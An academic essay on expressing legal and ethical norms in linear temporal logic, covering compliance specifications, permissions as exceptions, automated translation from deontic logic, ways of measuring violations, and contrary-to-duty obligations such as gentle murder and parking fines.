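The obvious candidate to test the proof on is G(*red → stop*) as T(*stop*, *red*). A run satisfies this formula exactly when it complies with O(*stop*|*red*), so condition 2 holds. The negation is equivalent to F(*red* ∧ ¬*stop*), "at some point the light is red and the car is moving". This means that a violation occurs, not that stopping at red lights is optional. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) use the same negation, which they call a "violation specification", in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*.

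So G(*red → stop*) fails as an explicit representation, as the theorem requires. But it involves no contradiction. A run on which the car always stops at red satisfies the formula and does not satisfy its negation. The problem arises only at the fourth step of the proof, which goes from "the run complies with the negated obligation" to "the run satisfies the negated formula". Condition 2 does not justify this step, because it concerns O(p|q), not ¬O(p|q). The proof also needs the condition that a run satisfies ¬T(p, q) if and only if it complies with ¬O(p|q). Presumably Neufeld and colleagues take this to be part of what "directly represents" means in condition 1.

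With the companion condition in place, the result is immediate. A run can comply with both an obligation and its negation, since nobody can break the second, but no run can satisfy both a formula and its negation. The argument does not depend on the temporal operators X and U, so it works against any language whose formulas are true or false of runs and whose negation is the ordinary one. Neufeld says much the same in explaining that the result arises "because we are talking about compliance, not truth".

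The deontic operator O would also fail condition 2. When the car rolls past the red light, it is violating an obligation to stop that is in force, so a deontic logic should make O(*stop*) true at that moment. If an obligation were true exactly when it was complied with, every violated obligation would be false, and no obligation in force could be violated. Theorem 1 is therefore a good reason to distinguish truth from compliance, but a weaker reason to prefer deontic logic to LTL.

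Another argument for the same conclusion comes closer to what LTL lacks. Two towns have identical streets, but only one forbids overnight parking. A driver in each town parks at ten in the evening and leaves at seven in the morning. The two runs have the same facts at every state, so every LTL formula over those facts has the same truth value on both. Yet "parking overnight is forbidden" is true in only one town, so no formula over these facts can express it. An engineer could add a label such as "overnight parking is forbidden here", and LTL could then handle the statement, but only because somebody had consulted the town's rules and set the label. The same argument applies to permission, since overnight parking is permitted in only one of the towns.

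### Turning exceptions into conditions

Even if permissions have no formulas of their own, they can affect the formulas for prohibitions and obligations. In an example from *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), a permission to use someone's private data creates an exception to the general ban on using it.

Start with an obligation that always applies, O(p), and a strong permission to do otherwise when q is true. Neufeld and colleagues treat the pair as Governatori treated the rules and exceptions of the Privacy Act, and replace it with the single conditional obligation O(p|¬q), whose compliance specification is G(¬q → p). If the obligation already has a condition, the exception joins it. The rule about red lights, with its exemption for ambulances on call, becomes

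G((*red* ∧ ¬*on call*) → *stop*).

An ambulance on call satisfies this formula whether it stops at a red light or drives on, so an unused permission no longer counts as a violation. An ordinary car that drives on makes the formula false. The formula therefore has neither of F's faults. It also admits the additional runs that a strong permission should admit, because the engineer has weakened the original constraint instead of just adding another.

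The method also handles conflicts between obligations. If O(p|q) takes priority over O(¬p|r), Neufeld leaves the first as it is and changes the second to O(¬p|r ∧ ¬q), so that the weaker obligation applies only where the stronger one does not. The dissertation's example is a parent who must not speed but ought to when taking a dying child to hospital.

Traffic law also shows how the conditions pile up. In another of Neufeld's examples, drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. With one label for each of these notions, the constraint is

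G(*red* → (¬*proceed* ∨ (*right* ∧ *safe*))).

If the agent has no label for "safe", the engineer has to replace *safe* with a list of everything safety involves, starting with the one-metre rule. An exception to an exception, such as one for junctions where a sign forbids turning right, would have to go inside the brackets. Neufeld and colleagues call this work "tedious, but not impossible", which seems right for a single rule.

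Some systems reverse the default. Ciabattoni and colleagues consider agents that may act only if a permission for the act is listed by the designer or follows from what the designer has listed. Each new permission enlarges what the agent may do, but it still works as an exception to a prohibition, in this case a ban on everything. If an agent may open a door only when q1 or q2 holds, the constraint is G(*open* → (q1 ∨ q2)), and a third permission adds a third condition.

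### Letting a program do it

For more than a few norms, Neufeld and colleagues propose to automate the work. They write the norms in a defeasible deontic logic, a logic whose rules hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. An algorithm called FindBadStates then does the following:

1. It goes through every subset of the available labels. Each subset is a possible description of a state.
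2. It hands the subset to a theorem prover as a set of facts, together with the norms, and asks which obligations are in force.
3. If an obligation is in force and the prover cannot establish that the state fulfils it, the algorithm adds the subset to a list of bad states.

Finally, the program writes an LTL formula that requires the agent to stay out of the bad states.

The Privacy Act is a good test because its third section extends one permission to another. We can leave out the destruction of information, which concerns what happens after a violation, and keep three labels: A (collecting personal information), C (a court order) and D (collecting medical information). The set of these labels has eight subsets.

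| Labels present | Obligations in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | not A, not D | fine |
| A | not A, not D | bad |
| D | not A, not D | bad |
| A, D | not A, not D | bad |
| C | none | fine |
| A, C | none | fine |
| C, D | none | fine |
| A, C, D | none | fine |

In the lower half of the table, C makes A permitted, which makes D permitted, so both prohibitions lapse. The upper half depends on an addition in Neufeld's dissertation, which gives the prover each absent label as a negated fact. In the 2022 version, the prover receives only the labels that are present, so it could not prove "not A" in the first row and would classify a firm that collects nothing as a violator.

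The formula that the program writes has a similar gap, and Neufeld did not close it. For each bad subset, formula (1) of Neufeld and colleagues requires that the labels in the subset never all be true together. For the three bad subsets of the Privacy Act this gives

G ¬A ∧ G ¬D ∧ G ¬(A ∧ D),

which simplifies to "the firm never collects either kind of information". A firm with a court order would violate this by doing what the court authorised. The reason is that G ¬A excludes every state in which A is true, including the states where C is true as well, although the algorithm found nothing wrong with them. An even smaller case shows the same problem. With the labels *red* and *stop* and the obligation to stop at red, the only bad subset is {*red*}. Formula (1) then becomes G ¬*red*, so that a car standing obediently at a red light is in breach.

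The remedy is to mention the absent labels too. The three conjuncts become

- G ¬(A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D),
- G ¬(¬A ∧ ¬C ∧ D),
- G ¬(A ∧ ¬C ∧ D).

Together they are equivalent to G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)). The corrected program's output is therefore equivalent to the formula for full compliance that Alechina and colleagues wrote by hand. For the car, the correction turns G ¬*red* into G ¬(*red* ∧ ¬*stop*), which is G(*red → stop*).

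Neufeld and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that the output is a compliance specification whenever the norms refer only to the available labels or to notions defined from them. One half of the proof is sound, because if a run contains a violation, some state on it has a bad set of labels, and the conjunct for that set is false. The other half relies on the assumption that if the formula is false, some state on the run has a label set on the bad list. Formula (1) as printed does not guarantee this, because the state that makes it false may have all the labels of a bad set plus another label that makes the state acceptable. If the conjuncts also include the absent labels, each is false for exactly one set of labels, and the proof works.

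The slip is easy to miss because it is often harmless. Formula (1) gives the right result whenever adding labels to a bad state leaves it bad. Neufeld illustrates the algorithm with an obligation to save electricity in an empty room, using the labels *on* and *empty*. The only bad subset contains both labels, so there are no absent ones to leave out. But when a strong permission depends on a label, such as a court order, adding that label makes a bad state acceptable. The printed formula gets such exceptions wrong, though it was partly meant to accommodate them.

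### One permission that depends on another

The algorithm answers part of the complaint that humans have to do the normative reasoning before they can use LTL, because the prover derives that the permission in Section 3 ultimately depends on a court order. Neufeld and colleagues tested a rule of the same form in a small computer game. A merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the other side. The merchant must be environmentally friendly, and both cutting down a tree and picking up the wood count as deforestation. As an exception, a merchant carrying no wood may pick some up. Under a further rule, if the merchant may pick up wood, it may also cut down a tree.

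A second algorithm describes each action by the change it brings about. The resulting formula applies only when the merchant already has wood, and it forbids the step from standing at a tree to standing at cut wood, and the step from standing at cut wood to having collected it. The best route under this constraint takes wood from exactly one tree. A *normative supervisor*, a program that consults the theorem prover at each step and removes forbidden actions, produces the same route. This match shows that the formula captures the intended exception. Neufeld and colleagues picked out the best routes by hand while the shielding software was still in development, so the comparison does not show an agent learning from the formula.

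The description of cutting down a tree is also too broad. Suppose cut wood already lies in the cell next to a tree. A merchant who has wood and walks from the tree to that cell goes from standing at a tree to standing at cut wood, and so breaks the constraint without cutting anything. This fault comes from describing actions by their effects, and would also arise for a plain prohibition.

To state the rule "if picking up is permitted, cutting down is permitted", Neufeld had to add a permission operator to the deontic logic as a temporary measure, because a rule can refer to a permission only if the logic can express it. The final LTL formula needs no such operator because the prover has already traced both permissions to the fact that the merchant has no wood. The reasoning about permissions is therefore done in the deontic logic, and the LTL formula records the result.

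### What the translation costs

The number of label sets doubles with every label, so ten labels have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million. The merchant's game has 29 labels, most of them for the contents of neighbouring cells, which makes about 537 million subsets. For each subset, the prover needs time proportional to the size of the set of norms. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the program has to run only once, before training. Neufeld adds that labels the norms don't mention can be left out. The merchant's environmental rules mention only whether the merchant is at a tree, is at cut wood, or has wood, which leaves eight subsets. Leaving out labels would help much less with a traffic code, whose many rules together mention almost everything a car can detect.

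Adding an exception requires a new formula. To let firms collect personal information with the person's consent, the program needs a fourth label, which doubles the table to sixteen subsets. The bad subsets are still {A}, {D} and {A, D}, but each conjunct now has to include the absence of consent. Adding a formula to the old constraint would not create the exception, for the same reason that it failed for the residents' parking exemption. The program can write the new formula, but as Neufeld notes, the computationally demanding algorithms then have to run again, and somebody has to reconfigure whatever method keeps the agent to the constraint.

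The third drawback remains even if computing time is unlimited. One can tell from G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) that a firm with a court order may collect medical information, but not that it may do so *because* it may collect personal information. Neufeld makes a similar complaint about the merchant's constraint, which mentions neither deforestation nor the duty to be environmentally friendly. Someone who wanted to know why the merchant left a tree standing would have to go back to the norms.

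Sometimes a permission does not appear in a temporal formula at all, even as a condition. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* describes a set of rules that lets people choose whether to have cats and does not mention bobcats, so cats are strongly permitted and bobcats only weakly. Since no rule forbids either animal, neither appears in a compliance specification, and the difference between them is lost. Suppose the landlord later bans all animals but lets existing permissions stand. Tenants may then keep their cats, but a tenant with a bobcat violates the ban. An engineer could derive this from the original rules and write the correct formula, but not from the old LTL constraint alone, because it contains no record that cats were ever allowed.

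## What does a temporal constraint say once it has been broken?

A prohibition, unlike a permission, can be violated. Suppose two cars are subject to the constraint G ¬*speeding* ("the car never speeds"), with one state per second. Car A speeds only at s5, while car B speeds in every state from s0 onwards. The formula is false of both runs. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) regards a lapse like car A's as "a very minor violation" and conduct like car B's as a major one, and objects that LTL does not distinguish them.

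### The trap state

Engineers often test a formula on a run by turning the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run one state at a time and stores only what affects the verdict. The automaton for G ¬*speeding* needs just two states of its own, *clean* and *broken*, because it only has to store whether the car has sped yet.

| Automaton is in | If the car is not speeding | If the car is speeding |
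|---|---|---|
| *clean* | stays in *clean* | moves to *broken* |
| *broken* | stays in *broken* | stays in *broken* |

The automaton starts in *clean*, and the formula is true of the run if the automaton stays there. Car B sends it to *broken* at s0, and car A does so at s5. *Broken* is a trap state, meaning the automaton can never leave it. From s6 on, the driver of car A could keep to the limit, park, or race through a village, and the formula would still be false of the run.

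Rewriting the norm as a violation specification, F *speeding*, does not help. Its automaton is the same with the two verdicts exchanged, so the formula becomes true at the first offence and stays true. Neufeld and colleagues, whose method relies on such specifications, had to deal with the same inescapable state, which they call a sink state.

Some formulas have no trap. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call an opening stretch of a run a "bad prefix" if every continuation violates the formula, and a "good prefix" if every continuation satisfies it. Car A's first bad prefix ends at s5. One of their examples, the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its start-up function, has prefixes of both kinds, because the verdict is final as soon as either event occurs. The formula G F *stop* ("the car stops again and again") has neither, because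 whatever the car has done so far, it may still stop infinitely often or never again. Rules that someone can break at a definite moment, such as a speed limit, a ban on collecting medical information, or a 30-day limit for payment, do have traps.

### A false formula is not a contradiction

A formula is inconsistent if it is true of no run, like G ¬*speeding* ∧ F *speeding*. G ¬*speeding* alone is true of every run on which the car keeps to the limit, whatever car A does. So car A's violation does not make G ¬*speeding* inconsistent, although Governatori holds that obligations differ from other constraints because "violations do not result in inconsistencies".

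A contradiction arises only if somebody also writes car A's conduct as a formula, such as X X X X X *speeding* ("the car is speeding at s5"), and asserts it together with the constraint. The compliance work that Governatori criticises checks for this kind of contradiction. For the Privacy Act, however, Governatori asks whether the run makes the formulas true. *Evaluating Compliance* (Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2018) defines compliance in this second way, so a violating run fails the test without any two statements contradicting each other.

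If a single run is described completely, the two tests agree on whether it complies, but they differ in what we can infer after a violation. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who kept reasoning from the inconsistent set could prove that car A must speed for the rest of the journey. We can't infer this from the fact that a run has failed a test. The consistency test is also too lenient when a description is incomplete. If we know only that a car sometimes brakes, its description is consistent with G ¬*speeding* because the car may never speed, but it may also speed every day.

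A violating run is excluded only if someone imposes the formula as a constraint on which runs are possible. Alechina, Dastani and Logan call this regimentation in *Reasoning about Normative Update*. Their method attaches a special atom to any state that violates a regimented norm and then deletes every run containing that atom, which makes the speeding run impossible rather than illegal.

Fix, in *The Error Condition*, draws a related distinction between descriptive and normative principles. Fruit that falls too fast falsifies a proposed law of gravity, but someone who drives on the left on Route 66 does not falsify American traffic law. Likewise, when a car violates G ¬*speeding*, an engineer who uses the formula as a test blames the car and keeps the formula. The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair against one way of using LTL, but not against LTL itself.

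A better complaint concerns the trap. Once the car has sped, the formula has the same truth value on every continuation, so it gives no reason to prefer a continuation in which the driver slows down over one in which they don't. A speed limit does give such a reason, because it still applies in the next second.

### Starting again and counting

The simplest reply is to evaluate the formula from a later state, or state by state, as with the car at the red light. G ¬*speeding* is true of car A's run when evaluated from s6 or any later state, and false of car B's run when evaluated from any state. If we count the states in which each car is speeding, car A has one after a minute and car B has sixty. Counting also distinguishes car A from a car that speeds for ten seconds.

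LTL can express any particular threshold on the number of violations. For example, F(*speeding* ∧ X F *speeding*) means that the car speeds in at least two different seconds. Alechina and colleagues build such formulas for conditional norms by nesting. The formula for three violations describes one violation and then requires the formula for two to hold from the next state. But no single formula gives the number of violations. A car that may speed at most three times breaks that constraint permanently at the fourth offence, so a fifth makes no difference to whether the constraint holds.

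Neufeld and colleagues keep a running count of violations by resetting the automaton after each one. For an ordinary conditional obligation, they return it to its initial state, so that it can detect the next violation. For an obligation that lasts over a period, they return it to the state it was in just before the violation, so that the obligation stays in force and each further day of violation is counted. Suppose the bank customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days is overdrawn on days 20 and 21. If the automaton went back to its initial state after day 20, it would lose the information that the customer has opened an account, and it would not detect the violation on day 21.

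The resets are instructions to the machine and have no counterpart in the formula. The formula also doesn't define what counts as one offence. If an engineer records the car's state every half second instead of every second, car B's sixty violations become 120, though the driver has done nothing different. A court might well call the whole minute a single offence. Someone has to take the unit for counting violations from the norm, and also decide that fewer violations are better.

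*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) does not offer such a count, because it counts the further steps a run would need to satisfy or violate the formula. Car A and car B have already violated G ¬*speeding*, and no number of further steps will make their runs satisfy it.

### A label for each violation

Another reply is to record the violation in the run itself. We add a label *viol* and require

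G(*viol* ↔ *speeding*).

This formula means that the label is present in exactly the seconds when the car speeds. If the record is correct, the formula is true of both cars' runs. A driver can break the speed limit without making the formula false, which is the behaviour Governatori wanted from a norm. The two runs now have different labels, with *viol* only at s5 in car A's run and everywhere in car B's.

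The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed to reduce deontic logic to the logic of necessity. As Neufeld and colleagues summarise his account, failing to fulfil an obligation necessarily results in a sanction. In symbols, "p is obligatory" becomes □(¬p → S), where □ means "necessarily" and S stands for the sanction. It is safer to read S as "a violation has occurred" than as an actual punishment, since many drivers speed without getting a ticket.

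Replacing "necessarily" with "always" in Anderson's formula gives G(*speeding* → *viol*), which is weaker. Necessity also covers situations that do not occur, whereas G covers only the states of one run. If a driver never speeds, G(*speeding* → *viol*) is true of the run whether or not the town has a speed limit, and so is G(*speeding* → ¬*viol*). The temporal version therefore only records violations and does not define obligation. The one-way arrow is too weak even to record violations correctly, because G(*speeding* → *viol*) is also true of a run in which *viol* holds at every second although the car sped only once.

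Alechina and colleagues give each conditional norm an atom of this kind, true in exactly the states where someone violates the norm, and add up its occurrences along the run. Their language can express questions such as whether an agent can reach the hospital while incurring at most two sanctions for speeding. The number of sanctions depends on the wording of the norm's condition, because a norm in this system lapses after a violation unless its condition is true again. Suppose the ban on speeding comes into force when a car *enters* the motorway. Car A and car B then incur one sanction each, since the ban lapses after the first offence. If the condition is that the car *is on* the motorway, the ban comes back into force every second, and car B incurs a sanction for each second of speeding.

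None of this makes *viol* bad, since the formula would have the same truth conditions if we renamed the label *blue*. Adding G ¬*viol* to forbid the label brings back the trap, because the two formulas together entail G ¬*speeding*. So the formulas have to permit the label, and something else has to discourage it. In the work of Alechina and colleagues, this is a limit on the sanctions an agent can incur, and in that of Neufeld and colleagues, it is a penalty in the agent's reward.

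### More than two verdicts

Adding a third verdict to "true" and "false" does not distinguish our two cars. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart add "inconclusive" for unfinished runs, a method that the Journal of Applied Logics survey later applied to norms. A monitor of this kind reports a violation as early as possible, but its verdict on G ¬*speeding* is inconclusive until the first offence and false from then on.

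*The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by the same three authors, splits the inconclusive verdict in two, depending on whether the constraint is currently satisfied. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) applies the resulting four verdicts to runs that end. While an invoice is unpaid but not yet due, the requirement to pay it is *temporarily violated*, since the customer can still pay. A speed limit is *temporarily satisfied* until someone speeds and *permanently violated* from then on, so both cars again get the same verdict.

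De Giacomo and colleagues work in LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. They show that each of the four verdicts has a formula that is true of exactly the unfinished runs with that verdict. One constraint can then take the permanent violation of another as its condition, and they use this to represent duties that arise from a violation.

Robust LTL, or rLTL, comes closest to what we want. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) keeps LTL's formulas but gives them five truth values, one for "true" and four for degrees of falsity. Each value is a string of four digits. For G ¬*speeding*, the digits are the ordinary truth values of four LTL formulas: G ¬*speeding*, F G ¬*speeding* ("from some point on, the car never speeds"), G F ¬*speeding* ("the car keeps to the limit infinitely often") and F ¬*speeding* ("the car keeps to the limit at least once").

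| Value | What the car does on an endless run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | never speeds |
| 0111 | speeds, but only in finitely many seconds |
| 0011 | speeds in infinitely many seconds and keeps to the limit in infinitely many |
| 0001 | keeps to the limit in at least one second, but only in finitely many |
| 0000 | always speeds |

Car A gets 0111 and car B gets 0000, so rLTL assigns them different values. However, a car that speeds for an hour and then never again also gets 0111. Tabuada and Neider wanted only the distinctions that formulas built from G and F can express, and such formulas cannot distinguish one bad second from ten identical ones in a row. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) also discusses the choice of five values in relation to an existing classification of temporal properties, and *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) extends the five values to branching time.

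This is a serious limitation for real journeys. Suppose car B speeds all the way from Vienna to Salzburg and then stays parked for ever. It speeds for only finitely many seconds, so it gets 0111, just like car A. If we let the run end at the destination instead, the two middle formulas both mean that the car is not speeding in the last second, which is not what we wanted to know.

Mascle and colleagues adapted rLTL to monitor unfinished runs, with a question mark for each digit that is still undecided. Before the journey the value is ????. Car B gets 0??? at its first second and keeps it while it continues speeding. Car A has ???1 until s4, because it has already kept to the limit, and 0??1 from s5 onwards. The two cars therefore get different values. But any car that has both sped and kept to the limit gets 0??1, whether it sped for one second out of a thousand or for 999, because nothing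 that happens in a finite time can settle the two middle digits.

They also report an experiment on Bauer and colleagues' test formulas. With three verdicts, 44% of these formulas can reach a point after which the result stays inconclusive whatever happens next, while none can with the robust values. This is a real improvement, but the standard is not very demanding, since settling one of the four digits is enough to meet it.

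Robust LTL also changes what happens when one requirement depends on another. Tabuada and Neider were concerned about specifications such as "if the environment always behaves, the system always behaves". In LTL, a single lapse by the environment makes this specification true whatever the system does. The formula N3 for the Privacy Act, G ¬A → G ¬D, had the same flaw, as the firm escaped the ban on collecting medical information (D) by collecting personal information (A). In rLTL, a conditional is fully true if its "then" part is violated no more severely than its "if" part, and otherwise takes the value of the "then" part. If the firm collects personal information once and medical information for ever after, the "if" part has the value 0111. The "then" part has only 0001, because the firm refrains from collecting medical information in only finitely many states. The conditional therefore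 has the value 0001, which reflects the offence. But in Governatori's case, which made the paradox famous, the firm collects each kind of information once. Both parts then have the value 0111, so the conditional is fully true and the paradox remains.

Here is how the replies compare, with a third car that speeds for one minute and then never again.

| Method | Separates one second from constant speeding? | Separates one second from one minute? | What has to come from outside the formula |
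|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of G ¬*speeding* | no | no | a reason to slow down after the first offence |
| Counting failures | yes | yes | the unit of counting, and a preference for fewer |
| Violation label | yes | yes | a correct record, and a cost for each label |
| Three or four verdicts | no | no | a response to the violation |
| Robust LTL, endless runs | yes | no | a reason to act on the ranking |

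Robust LTL is the only one of these with a built-in ranking, which orders its values from 0000 up to 1111. Tabuada and Neider count it as an advantage that designers need not supply penalties or priorities. But a fixed ranking can suit some norms badly. If an employee must never disclose a secret, the first disclosure does most of the damage, so an employee who discloses it once and never again has not come close to obeying. Robust LTL would still assign this behaviour 0111, the highest value available after a violation.

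LTL is less limited than the first row of the table suggests. Tabuada and Neider show that one can translate every rLTL formula into LTL and back, and each digit of a robust value is the truth value of an ordinary formula. So LTL can distinguish car A from car B, for example with F G ¬*speeding*. But it cannot distinguish them by the truth value of G ¬*speeding* alone, or specify which of the two runs the driver should prefer.

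### Must a norm be breakable?

Governatori's remarks about violation also suggest that a rule nobody could break would not be a norm. Philosophers call this the "error condition". As Fix states it, a principle can be a norm for what I do only if I can act wrongly by its standard. It is the counterpart of the better-known principle that "ought" implies "can".

How demanding the condition is depends on what "can" means. As Fix explains, Lavin (2004) distinguishes two main readings in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*. On the *logical* reading, there only has to be some kind of action that would violate the principle if the agent did it. On the *imperatival* reading, the agent must also be able to perform such an action. Lavin attributes the imperatival reading to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a rational being must be able to "disobey, resist, or fail to follow"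 an imperative. Lavin rejects that reading and accepts the logical one.

A temporal formula meets the logical condition if it is false of at least one run, so G ¬*speeding* passes and *park* ∨ ¬*park* fails. Whether a formula meets the imperatival condition depends on the agent. An ordinary car can produce a run that makes G ¬*speeding* false, but a car with a perfect speed limiter cannot. Breakability therefore cannot distinguish norms from temporal formulas on either reading.

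The classic case against the imperatival reading is Kant's holy will, which by nature always wills what the moral law requires. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant holds that such a will stands under the same objective laws as we do, but that no imperatives apply to it. "Ought" would be out of place because a holy will already does what it ought to do. The error condition tends to conflate being commanded with being subject to the law, but for Kant only being *commanded* requires the possibility of going wrong. Korsgaard's remark is about imperatives, so she may not disagree with Kant on this narrower point.

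Lavin's own argument uses a person who has become perfectly rational. This person always acts correctly, and not by accident, but might have turned out otherwise. If a principle applied only to those who could still violate it, becoming perfectly rational would release this person from the principle that makes their actions correct.

Fix replies that this gets the nature of error wrong. Tripping is something that can happen to a person who is walking, not a second skill alongside walking. If deviating were an activity on a par with complying, Fix argues, the principle governing our actions would amount either to a tautology, "do or do not do A", which nobody could violate, or to a contradiction, "do and do not do A", which nobody could follow. Even a perfectly developed ability can fail through outside interference, as when a tornado ends a walk. Perfect agents of this earthly kind can therefore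 still go wrong, and the error condition does not exclude them. The reply seems right about people, but it doesn't address the holy will, which is not subject to outside interference.

Cars are in the same position as Fix's walker. G ¬*speeding* can turn out false of any real car, because a limiter can break and a steep hill can push a car past the limit with the engine off. The nearest thing to a holy will is an agent in a model from which a designer has deleted every violating run. Alechina and colleagues still call the constraints in that case "norms which cannot be violated by agents", although they also write that enforced norms differ from physical constraints because agents can violate them. Kant would presumably say that such an agent is under a law but not under a command. Either way, the trap state does no harm in such a model, because no run reaches it.

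## Can a temporal constraint say how to make up for a wrong?

Once a car has sped, G ¬*speeding* gives the driver no reason to prefer one continuation over another. Norms often do, and some of them apply only after a wrong. If you have hurt a friend, you should apologise, and if you return a library book late, you must pay a fine. These are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when somebody violates another, primary obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives both examples and explains that we need such duties because most of us neglect our primary duties from time to time and should then "make the best of a bad situation".

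### Gentle murder

Forrester published the most awkward case in 1984, and philosophers call it "gentle murder". It has two rules:

- Do not kill.
- If you kill, kill gently.

Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother for an inheritance. He will break the first rule however he does it, but the rules still rank not killing above killing gently, and killing gently above killing brutally. Killing gently is still wrong because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Doe may not kill his mother, then he may not kill her gently either.

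Paying a parking fine, by contrast, settles the matter. Governatori calls such duties compensatory obligations. Someone who breaks a rule and then fulfils the compensatory obligation is still in a legal situation, though a less ideal one than if they had kept the rule. Governatori also allows for duties that arise from a violation without making up for it, and the duty to kill gently is one of them.

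*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example from current law. A "notified body" assesses whether AI systems conform to the Act, and a public authority designates it for this work. If the body fails in its obligations, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body's violation therefore creates a duty for another party. Withdrawing the designation does not correct the body's wrong assessments, so the duty does not seem to be compensatory.

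The two kinds of case also differ in timing. A driver pays the fine after parking, but Doe can be gentle only during the killing itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logicians Carmo and Jones require any adequate treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations to cover cases that don't involve time.

### Formulas for a parking fine

It is easiest to start with the fine. Suppose nobody may park in a certain street, and anyone who does must pay. Governatori's first attempt at the duty to destroy in the Privacy Act would here become

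(G ¬*park* ∧ *park*) → G *pay*.

As before, the "if" part is a contradiction, so the formula holds even on a run where the driver parks every day and never pays. The "then" part is also wrong, because G *pay* would require the driver to pay at every moment from then on. Governatori notes that the duty to compensate is an achievement obligation.

Governatori's connective ⊗ avoids both problems. Alechina and colleagues show that ordinary LTL can express ¬*park* ⊗ *pay* as

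G ¬*park* ∨ F(*park* ∧ F *pay*).

Consider a driver who parks at s0, pays at s1, parks again at s2, and then does neither ever again.

| Evaluated from | G ¬*park* | F(*park* ∧ F *pay*) | ¬*park* ⊗ *pay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | false | true | true |
| s1 | false | false | false |
| s2 | false | false | false |
| s3 and later | true | false | true |

If we evaluate the formula only from s0, it is true because the driver paid one fine, even though the driver did not pay the other. Governatori's test for compliance requires the formula to be true from every state, and it is false from s1 and s2, so the run fails the test.

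Under that stricter test, ⊗ is equivalent to a simpler formula, "every offence is eventually followed by a payment":

G(*park* → F *pay*).

If the driver pays at or after every offence, then from any state either no offence is still to come or the next one is paid for, so the ⊗ formula is true. Conversely, if the driver parks at some state and never pays from then on, both halves of the formula are false at that state. So if we require the formula at every state, ⊗ expresses nothing that "always" and "eventually" can't already express.

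The simpler formula still lets one fine cover several offences. A driver who parks illegally on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and pays one fine on Thursday satisfies it, because that payment comes after all three offences. Like the formulas for the Privacy Act, it also sets no deadline.

Adding a deadline is easy. G(*park* → X *pay*) requires payment at the next state, and G(*park* → (X *pay* ∨ X X *pay*)) allows payment at either of the next two states. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the tighter deadline in an example where an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to see to it that an order goes out next. In LTL, the second duty becomes G(¬*full* → X *order*). A deadline can also be an event. If each state is one day and the driver must pay no later than the day of a court hearing, the formula is G(*park* → (¬*hearing*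 U *pay*)).

If the offence comes in the last state of a finite run, ordinary "next" makes the formula false, while weak "next" makes it true even though the driver has made no reparation.

A deadline of one state also solves the problem of shared payments, because two different offences then need payments at two different states. With a deadline of two states, a driver who parks at s0 and s1 can cover both offences by paying once at s2. If payments may come arbitrarily late, no LTL formula can require a separate payment for each offence, because an equivalent automaton would need to count an unlimited number of unpaid fines with a fixed number of states. LTL can require separate payments if the law limits the number of unpaid fines, for example to three.

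### Two standards of compliance

Neufeld and colleagues ask what happens when we look for a formula for the whole set of norms instead of the repair alone. They define two standards:

- A run is *fully compliant* if it violates no obligation in the set.
- A run is *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation it violates, the set contains a contrary-to-duty obligation that comes into force exactly when that violation occurs, and the run complies with it.

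Every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant on this definition, because it has nothing to make up for. (Alechina and colleagues reserve "weakly compliant" for runs with at least one violation.)

Let O(p|q) be a primary obligation and O(r|s) its contrary-to-duty obligation, where s is true exactly when q is true and p is false. Neufeld and colleagues prove two propositions about such pairs, assuming that no other obligation in the set conflicts with either obligation in the pair.

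Proposition 1 is that under full compliance the secondary obligation is redundant. The proof is short:

- If a run fully complies with the whole set, it also fully complies with the set without O(r|s), which demands less.
- Now suppose a run fully complies with the set without O(r|s). It complies with O(p|q), so q is never true while p is false. Then s is never true, the secondary obligation never comes into force, and the run cannot violate it.

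The formula for full compliance in the gentle murder example is G ¬*kill* ∧ G(*kill* → *gentle*). The second half is true of every run on which Doe never kills, so the formula is equivalent to G ¬*kill*. If we give the formula to an agent, the rule about gentleness has no effect, because a gentle killing and a brutal one both make the formula false.

The second rule is redundant because a fully compliant run never reaches a state where it applies. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a way to check such a rule anyway. The researchers forced their agent to make a move that violated its primary duty, then verified the secondary duty from the resulting state. An engineer could do the same with an LTL formula if the model included states that a compliant agent never reaches.

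Proposition 2 is that under weak compliance the *primary* obligation is redundant. It needs two further conditions: no norm in the set may depend on the primary obligation being in force, and the secondary obligation may not have a contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. The proof goes as follows:

- Suppose a run weakly complies with the whole set. Removing O(p|q) takes away one demand and, since no other norm depends on it, does not bring any new one into force. So the run weakly complies with the smaller set.
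- Now suppose a run weakly complies with the smaller set, which still contains O(r|s). A violation of O(r|s) could not be made good, because no further obligation covers it. The run must therefore comply with O(r|s).
- Put O(p|q) back. If the run violates it, the run still complies with the contrary-to-duty obligation for that violation, and weak compliance demands nothing more.

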